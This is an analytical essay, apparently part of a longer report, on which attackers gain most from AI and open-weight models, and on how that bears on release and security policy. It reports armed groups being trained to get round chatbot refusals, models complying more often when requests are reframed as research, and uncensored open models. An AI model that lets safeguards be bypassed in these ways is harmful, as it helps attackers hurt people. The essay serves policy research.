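Boko Haram, a jihadist insurgency in north-east Nigeria with two rival factions, is the best-documented case of an armed group using AI. Antonia Juelich of the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy held 57 interviews with 27 former members, according to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*. *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (Juelich, 2026) dates the interviews to summer 2025 and early 2026.

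Former members said both factions had set up AI units behind the front line. These units paid for subscriptions on several platforms, put commanders' questions to the models and passed back the answers. Foreign jihadists, some linked to Islamic State, brought laptops and taught selected commanders how to use the tools and get round refusals. One session drew 30 to 50 people.

The group already had fighters, weapons, money and years of combat experience. It was short of engineers and military planners, and AI partly filled that gap. Members described using it to identify captured equipment, repair weapons, improve explosives and review attacks that had gone wrong. One recalled sending 200 fighters and losing 60, then learning with AI's help that 20 were sometimes enough. A leading state has its own planners and weapons engineers, so the same advice would help it little.

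This fits premise 4, but Juelich did not measure how much the group gained or claim that AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible. Former members may also credit AI with improvements that came from experience. AI advice also doesn't replace skill. The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning* reports that 18 fighters died while training for a trench jump that AI had recommended.

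Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the tools themselves. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says this was because leaders wanted to keep oversight, so it doesn't necessarily show that untrained people get little from AI.

Other writers expect modest effects. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?* argues that AI makes some terrorist activities more efficient, but that there is limited evidence it makes groups much more capable. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary". Boko Haram's former members mostly described gains in efficiency, though such gains can still lead to more deaths in an insurgency.

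### Lone attackers

*Guardrails Under Test*, an article from West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, identifies people who radicalise themselves as the greater concern. It describes the work of Tech Against Terrorism, which has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI served as an operational assistant. These cases are linked to more than 70 deaths, an average of roughly two per case.

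A lone attacker may lack resolve as much as knowledge. Over a long conversation, a chatbot that takes the plan seriously can settle doubts and correct mistakes, even if no single answer is decisive. Premise 3 doesn't account for this kind of help, and a crude attack may need few complementary skills. But the tally doesn't show how many of these people would have gone ahead without AI, so it leaves open whether they gained more than an organised group would have.

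### Which models do terrorists need?

Boko Haram's AI tools included ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) describes the group's AI tools as mostly closed. DeepSeek is an open model, but members may have used it through the company's hosted chatbot. When a platform blocked an account, trained users switched to another, so access to closed models seems to have been good enough.

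Lone users may not need that training. Juelich reports that in November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, got viable plans for terrorist attacks from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

Tech Against Terrorism tested 27 models, 23 of them open, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Testers asked single questions without following up. About a third of the responses gave real help beyond what an ordinary search would return. Models complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was to cause harm, and with 42% when testers changed it to research.

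The test showed no clear split in safety between open and closed models. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. But two open models with their safety training deliberately removed complied with 89% and 100% of requests. The test included only four closed models, so it is a poor guide to closed models in general.

As in biology, open weights could become more useful to terrorists if closed developers improve their safeguards. *Guardrails Under Test* argues that a modified open model run on private hardware would suit terrorists well because it is cheap and adaptable, and its use goes unobserved. An article in War on the Rocks makes a similar case about open models in general, though its author co-founded a company that sells safety services to AI developers. An organised group could set up such a model and share it with many cells.

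### The Belfer Center's predictions

Juelich also co-wrote *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, which Harvard's Belfer Center published in October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. This one examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine predictions that events could prove false.

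In *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (Pazzanese, 2026), lead author Stephen Casper defines a major event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. He expects the attackers to use a poorly safeguarded closed model or an open-weight one.

That forecast rules out only a well-safeguarded closed model, and it concerns the attackers' access rather than their resources. The size of the event suggests attackers with some training, although this is an inference from the threshold and not one of Casper's predictions. A small hacking team might do $1 billion of damage from a few computers, while a biological attack on that scale would take laboratory skills that novices have not yet shown.

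The pre-mortem also leaves out conventional attacks, for which Boko Haram used AI. Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to take such attacks as seriously as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, because explosives have often killed more people than the worst chemical attack. In conventional attacks, AI probably adds the most capability to organised groups that have fighters and weapons but few experts, though it may encourage lone attackers the most.

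### Propaganda

Propagandists used to pay people to write, and AI has made fluent text almost free. CSIS notes that it also cuts the cost of images, audio, video and translation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that, in experiments, AI-generated content can change people's beliefs as effectively as human writing. But a post can only persuade people who see it, and their attention is still scarce. To get it, a campaign needs established accounts, advertising money, friendly news outlets or a well-known name.

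Suppose the number of posts a propaganda campaign gets to real readers each day is either the number it can write or the number it can get in front of people, whichever is smaller. AI removes the limit on writing.

| Campaign (illustrative numbers) | Can write without AI | Can get in front of readers | Extra posts read with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone user | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Commercial influence firm | 1,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |
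| Large state operation | 20,000 | 22,000 | 2,000 |

The lone user gains nothing because writing wasn't what limited them. The firm gains most because it has accounts and contacts but too few writers. A smaller state with a foreign broadcasting service and few native speakers would be in a similar position. The large operation gains fewer readers than the firm, though it could also spend less on wages, a saving the table doesn't include.

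The order would change if reaching a large audience stopped being difficult. A platform's recommendation system sometimes shows an unknown person's post to millions of people, and AI agents might learn to build convincing accounts on their own. In either case, lone users could gain far more than the table shows.

Influence operations that use AI can still struggle to find an audience. In May 2024 OpenAI announced that it had disrupted five covert influence operations that used its models. STOIC, an Israeli company that manages political campaigns, ran one of them, and the others originated in Russia, China and Iran. STOIC used AI to write articles and comments about subjects such as the war in Gaza and the Indian election. OpenAI found that this content attracted little engagement except from STOIC's own fake accounts, and that none of the five operations had gained a meaningfully larger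 audience by using its models.

This supports the idea that influence operations are limited mainly by their ability to reach an audience. It doesn't support the claim that commercial firms gain most, since STOIC seems to have gained no more reach than the state-linked operations did. The operations also used much weaker models than today's, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* still described real-world manipulation with AI as documented but not widespread.

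Open weights probably add little to the writing of propaganda. A request for a political comment rarely looks dangerous, so a closed model is unlikely to refuse it. The main advantage of open weights is privacy. Firms with paying clients and governments that want to deny involvement have more to lose from exposure than most lone users.

### Nuclear weapons

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either usually takes large plants that inspectors and satellites can detect. Allison and Herzog (2025) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that AI could still remove some obstacles. It might guide less experienced staff through weapon design, help plan the production of nuclear material, and make it easier to manufacture parts that export controls now make hard to obtain. Nobody would have to train a model specially for this, because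 developers already have commercial reasons to improve its mathematics, coding and engineering.

These abilities are of little use to a novice or a criminal gang without nuclear material, and Breaking Defense notes that no terrorist group has carried out a nuclear attack. States that already have scientists, industry or civilian nuclear plants are the ones likely to benefit.

Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced states that understand the whole process of making nuclear fuel but have not built weapons. AI can't add much to what these states know about fuel, though it might help them design a weapon or hide a programme. A country with a few reactors and gaps in its expertise could learn more from a model, but would still have to build the plants it lacks. Either group could therefore be the one that gains most from AI, and both have far more resources than a typical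 moderately resourced attacker.

States that already have nuclear weapons could gain too. Allison and Herzog suggest that AI might help them develop pure-fusion warheads, which would not need the fission explosion that sets off today's thermonuclear weapons. As with biological design tools, that would be a new capability, which weakens premise 2.

Allison and Herzog also discuss an objection from Montgomery, who thinks states may struggle to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes, as many have in the past. They reply that AI is a general-purpose commercial product, so most states will already have people who know how to use it. That makes the software easier to adopt, but states still need people to build and run the plants.

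Allison and Herzog model a race between technologies that help states hide a weapons programme and technologies that help others detect one. They give each of the ten states a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret programme, for a combined rate of 0.05 attempts a year. In the model, detection starts with a large lead, but once concealment is far enough ahead, about 90% of attempts escape notice.

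In their slowest scenario, concealment overtakes detection after about 6.3 years. Nearly all the undetected attempts in the first decade therefore come in the last 3.7 years:

3.7 × 0.05 × 0.9 ≈ 0.17

If R is the expected number of undetected attempts, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R), or about 16% here. The crossover comes sooner if progress is faster.

| Concealment technology doubles every | Chance of an undetected attempt in ten years | Same, with large early investment in detection |
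|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% |

If states also become more willing to try once detection falls behind, the 33% rises to 76%. Better detection does little in the fastest scenario, so Allison and Herzog also recommend other measures, including export controls on open-weight models that someone could fine-tune for weapons work.

However, an undetected attempt may still fail to produce a bomb, and the growth rates are assumptions that cover 3D printing and other tools as well as AI. The model also can't be used to test who gains most, because it includes only ten capable states and so assumes from the start that the actors are in the middle of the range.

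Open weights could matter more for nuclear weapons than for propaganda or terrorism. If a government asked a foreign company's model about bomb design, the model might refuse and, worse, the company could learn of the government's interest. Running a private copy of an open model avoids both problems, and a state with a nuclear industry could afford the hardware. But there is no public case of a state using an open model this way.

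The table below compares the likely gains from AI in general, rather than from open release.

| Field | Scarce input | Probable main gainer | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised armed attacks | Engineers and planners, which AI partly replaces | Established groups with fighters and weapons | Good that groups use AI, weak on how much they gain |
| Lone attacks | Resolve and basic planning, which AI can partly supply | Novices | Weak: recorded cases without a comparison |
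| Propaganda | Audiences and distribution, which AI supplies only in part | Commercial firms and smaller states | Weak: mostly reasoning, and one firm that gained little reach |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear material and plants, which AI does not supply | States with a nuclear industry but no weapons | Very weak: reasoning and simulations |

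## If the middle gains most, what follows for harm and for release?

Even if moderately resourced attackers gain the most from open weights, they may not cause the most added harm. That also depends on how often each group attacks and how much damage a successful attack does. Anyone deciding whether to release a model has to consider the added harm from all groups, as well as how release affects defenders and everyone else.

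### From gain to harm

If AI changes only the chance that an attack succeeds, a group's added harm in a year is:

added harm = attempts × gain in chance of success × damage per success

| Attacker (invented numbers) | Attempts a year | Gain in chance of success | Damage per success | Added damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 0.005 | $0.1 million | $5 million |
| Middle groups | 300 | 0.2 | $2 million | $120 million |
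| Leading states | 20 | 0.02 | $50 million | $20 million |

In this example, the middle groups gain most per attempt and also cause most of the added damage. But there are so many novices that they would add as much damage as the middle groups if a better model raised their gain to 0.12. At 0.15, novices would add $150 million, more than any other group, even though the middle groups would still gain more per attempt. States would also match the middle groups' added damage at a gain of 0.12 because, although they attack rarely, each success is very costly.

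AI can change the other two numbers as well. Suppose the middle groups' chance of success rises from 30% to 50%, as in the table, and their attempts also double from 300 to 600. Their added damage is then $420 million, compared with $120 million from the higher success rate alone. A trial that measures only success rates would miss the other $300 million.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, modelled nine kinds of cyberattack this way, counting attackers and attempts per attacker separately. They found that AI did not consistently help low-level attackers more than high-level ones, or the reverse, and that no single factor accounted for most of the added risk. The nine security experts they asked for estimates disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities.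 So the numbers that uplift trials leave out are also the ones experts find hardest to estimate. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact figures.

Even the current damage from cybercrime is uncertain. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses an estimate of $500 billion a year worldwide, with a plausible range of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. To account for how a developer releases a model, the paper multiplies the harm from AI by an exposure factor. Its illustrative values are 1 for a service open to the public, lower for restricted access and possibly higher for open weights. In its simplest form, the factor is the same for every attacker, so showing who gains from openness would require a separate factor for each group of attackers.

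### Turning a laboratory result into a risk estimate

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, works through the step from uplift to harm for one kind of biological attack. Righetti, a researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, considers individuals or groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. The model multiplies six numbers:

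1. how many people have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment
2. the share who could make a known virus in a laboratory
3. the share of those who could also manage it in practice, where they would have to obtain materials and avoid detection
4. the share who would try in a given year
5. the chance that an attack starts an epidemic with at least 10,000 deaths
6. the number of deaths if it does

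Righetti then supposes that a trial finds a large effect, with AI raising the share of science graduates who can make an influenza virus from 1% to 11% and also helping them write satisfactory attack plans. On these assumptions, the annual chance of such an epidemic rises from 0.15% to 1.05%, and expected deaths rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year. At about $8.75 million per life, the value an American government agency uses, the additional deaths would cost roughly $100 billion a year.

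The table shows Righetti's central estimates for three groups. Multiplying them through gives the approximate shares in the last column.

| Group | People with enough money | Could make the virus, without and with AI | Would try each year, per million, without and with AI | Share of added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory biologists with PhDs | 150,000 | 20%, 40% | 0.3, 0.3 | 10% |
| Science graduates | 20 million | 1%, 11% | 0.03, 0.06 | 70% |
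| Others | 200 million | 0.1%, 1% | 0.01, 0.02 | 20% |

A biologist with a PhD gains 20 percentage points in laboratory success, twice as much as a science graduate, but biologists account for only about a tenth of the added risk because there are so few of them. The invented example showed the same reversal, though here it partly reflects Righetti's assumption that AI would double the biologists' success rate.

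The results depend heavily on how many trained biologists would attempt an attack and how deadly the worst epidemics would be, neither of which a laboratory trial can measure. Expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year if only the science graduates' laboratory success rises to 10%, and below 33,000 if only their willingness to try rises to one in a million, but they exceed 100,000 if both rise. So AI could do much more harm if news of easier methods also attracted more people to try.

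Righetti's 90% range for the annual risk with AI runs from 0.15% to 12.75%. Six experts and five superforecasters reviewed the model, and their median estimates were somewhat lower, with the risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6%. They had read Righetti's reasoning first, so their broad agreement is not independent support. Anterola and colleagues tried a similar approach to biology and concluded that the evidence was too thin to produce a usable number.

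The trial result is also hypothetical, since Active Site's experiment found no sign of a ten-point gain among novices in 2025. Parry and colleagues report that forecasters' estimates of biological risk converged after they had seen this finding and one another's forecasts.

Righetti focuses on people without expertise partly because he thinks AI would make the biggest difference to them. He cites a 2024 assessment that gave novices at most a 5% chance of making a pandemic virus, compared with 40–50% for somewhat capable groups and 55–75% for highly skilled individuals. If those figures are right, many moderately resourced attackers have less room to improve than novices do. But the figures are hard to reconcile with Anthropic's tests, in which biologists with PhDs produced incomplete protocols.

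### What are removable safeguards worth?

The safeguards built into an open model stop only people who can't or won't remove them. Suppose they prevent 60% of the novices' added damage, 5% of the middle groups' and none of the states'. With the first set of invented numbers, they prevent $9 million of $145 million in damage, or 6%. If the novices' gain is instead 0.15, they prevent $96 million of $290 million, or 33%. The more of the damage moderately resourced attackers cause, the smaller the share such safeguards prevent.

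Safeguards can still be worth including. In Commey's model, they are worthwhile if the misuse they deter outweighs the defensive work they obstruct, after accounting for any other drawbacks and benefits. Commey starts by assuming that safeguards deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, reduce the value of defensive work by 13% and do nothing against sophisticated attackers. Commey chose these numbers without data on real users.

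Safeguards may deter novices less than this suggests, since novices can download "uncensored" versions of open-weight models. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report thousands of these on Hugging Face, including hundreds made from gpt-oss.

Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is harder to reverse. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) guesses that leaving out certain virology data, or making a model forget it, could cut the risk from amateur bioterrorists by a factor of two or three. As with Evo 2, a trained team could restore some of the missing ability, so this measure would also mainly hinder novices.

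### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only people who have no other way to get the same capability. If moderately resourced attackers really lack substitutes, withholding would delay them, and they have the skills to do harm with a released model in the meantime. The argument that they gain most can therefore sound more reassuring than it is, because it also implies that states already have what they need and novices can't use the model.

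Withholding also delays defenders without substitutes, such as a small hospital or the volunteers who maintain a widely used program. In Commey's example, the model is equally useful to attackers and defenders, but attackers take an average of five years to find a substitute and defenders take an average of eight months. After one year, release has added 0.82 to the attackers' expected capability and 0.22 to the defenders'. If the waiting times were swapped, defenders would gain more. The case for withholding therefore depends on whether a criminal gang finds a substitute faster than a hospital does, which nobody has measured.

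Having a model is also different from being protected by it. A defender who finds a flaw has to write a fix, test it and get people to install it. Some developers try to allow for this by giving selected defenders access before everyone else. Commey calculates the chance that a defender finishes this work during the head start and before attackers find a substitute:

chance = μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

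Here μ is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ is the rate at which attackers find substitutes, and τ is the length of the head start in years. Commey's starting value for μ is 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. Using the earlier values of λ, 0.3 for the middle group and 2.5 for a leading state, a one-year head start works 84% of the time against the middle group and 50% of the time against the state. If defenders needed two years on average to put protection in place and attackers needed three months to find a substitute, it would work 11% of the time.

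The formula describes one representative defender, so it doesn't count people the developer never invited. After its trouble with refusals in July, Hugging Face recommended that organisations keep a vetted model of their own for emergencies. Commey suggests that closed developers could set up emergency access for responders whose identity they have verified. Either measure would reduce what defenders lose when a developer withholds its weights from the public.

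When a state already has an equivalent model, withholding the weights does nothing to slow that state and may deprive its targets of a useful tool. Commey concludes that withholding is then justified only if it prevents enough misuse by others, or enough lasting damage, to make up for that loss.

### Comparing four release policies

Commey combines these effects in a model that scores four policies. Controlled access keeps the weights private. A defender-first policy gives selected defenders early access and publishes the weights later. The other two publish the weights immediately, one with safeguards and one with minimal restrictions. Each score is a policy's total benefit over time minus its expected harm, so a higher score (here, one closer to zero) is better.

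Commey also ran the model with 2,048 combinations of assumptions, then repeated the exercise with a wider range of values for each assumption.

| Policy | Score on starting assumptions | Best policy, main range | Best policy, wider range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, then open | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Open with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
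| Open with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of the combinations tried, not probabilities that a policy is right. Just widening the ranges makes controlled access win almost as often as open release with safeguards. Under the starting assumptions, the best head start for defenders is 1.72 years, but Commey considered only head starts of up to two years and warns against treating the result as a recommendation.

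Two assumptions about attackers affect how often controlled access wins. It wins in 2.5% of combinations when opportunistic misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, and in 38.2% when it is in the highest. As sophisticated attackers get faster at finding substitutes, the share falls from 25.3% to 12.9%. Controlled access can therefore make sense whether the danger comes from capable groups without substitutes or from large numbers of novices, but it makes least sense when the most dangerous attackers can quickly find a substitute.

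The results also depend on how much good Commey assumes open models do. Commey starts by assuming that open release with safeguards has more than four times the annual benefit of controlled access. When the extra benefits of release are in the lowest quarter of their range, controlled access comes out ahead 31.5% of the time, compared with 6.5% when they are in the highest quarter. The model is useful for identifying which assumptions a disagreement depends on, but it provides no evidence about which policy works best in practice.

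### Could the benefits outweigh many deaths?

Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that open models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 expected deaths a year, compared with a world in which nobody publishes such models and closed ones have good safeguards. He still thinks open release may be worthwhile despite this direct harm.

Most of those deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which he says killed around 30 million people. He puts the increase in that chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 deaths a year, so the higher figure requires an increase of about 0.33 points or deadlier pandemics. Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths is much lower, but it covers only very small groups and measures the effect of AI in general rather than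 open release.

Greenblatt doubts that ordinary economic benefits would justify such a toll. His case rests on the larger danger of people losing control of far more powerful AI systems. He puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expected deaths from takeover and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the big companies retrain models and study their inner workings, which could help make later systems safer. They also let more people see what AI can do.

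Twenty per cent of humanity is about 1.6 billion people, so on his numbers each year of open release would offset its harm if it reduced those expected deaths by just 0.006%. Someone who thought the danger was 1,000 times smaller would need a reduction of about 6%, which is much harder to believe. The argument is therefore convincing mainly to people who already expect a catastrophe and think outside research would help prevent it.

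Greenblatt doesn't campaign for release, which he describes as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thinks the benefits would shrink if companies gave safety researchers better access to closed models. He expects open release to become harmful once models can greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or significantly speed up the development of biological weapons. Greenblatt was writing in 2025, and his argument may not apply to an open model that could help expert teams as much as Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 could.

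His estimate of the harm is mostly about amateurs. If premise 3 is right and amateurs still can't do the laboratory work, release does less direct harm and his conclusion is easier to accept. If the main danger comes from trained groups instead, the harm depends on how many of them want to start a pandemic and whether they could do so anyway.

### The strongest case for withholding

A developer can publish its weights later, but it can't take them back once they are out. That is a good reason to wait when nobody knows how many attackers a model would help. Özcan and colleagues want developers to meet stricter conditions for more capable models, and suggest that in high-risk fields some weights might eventually go only to verified users. They argue that without shared standards, each developer must judge its own release.

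Some experts also expect restrictions to work. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* describes a survey of 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters. The median specialist put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several hypothetical levels of ability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports on the same research. Experts expected the risk to fall back close to its starting level if developers kept the weights of frontier models private and protected the models against jailbreaks, and if companies that sell synthetic DNA and similar materials also had to check their customers and orders.

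The forecast for the two measures together can't show how much withholding weights would achieve alone. Greenblatt thinks much better screening of DNA orders could eliminate most of the risk from amateurs at this level of capability, and screening works whichever model the customer has used. It would help less against hacking or propaganda, because the attacker doesn't need to order anything.

The main practical objection to withholding a model's weights is that attackers can use a rival developer's open model instead, as Russia and North Korea could. Withholding therefore works best when the model is well ahead of every open alternative, or when the leading developers all agree to withhold theirs.

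### How closely should developers guard their weights?

Google expects low- and medium-resourced attackers to gain most from AI in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but to be poor at stealing model weights. It balances that limited ability against the damage a leak could do, since defences against some of these weapons are difficult to build. For models that could help such attackers cause severe harm, it recommends "Security Level 2+", RAND's second level with some additions.

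The additions include background checks, staff who look for insider threats and a 24-hour response team. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a GovAI researcher, earlier versions recommended only the second level. The researcher welcomes the change but criticises the framework for relying on Google's own judgement, with little external accountability.

The reasoning has a gap, because the thief and the eventual attacker can be different people. A state or a disgruntled employee could steal the weights and publish or sell them, and then even an attacker with few resources could use them. Google also applies the same standard to nuclear and biological weapons. In nuclear weapons, AI would probably help states with a nuclear industry most, and some of those states are very good at hacking.

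Google considers more than who gains in its rules for other risks. It recommends the same security level for models that could greatly help hackers, though it acknowledges that well-resourced states might want them. It expects automated defences to limit the damage and thinks tighter security would slow innovation too much. It recommends Level 4 for a model that could fully automate AI research, because a thief could use it to build much more dangerous models.

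The framework also lets Google accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks. The argument about poorly resourced thieves can't support that decision, because it applies only while the weights are private.
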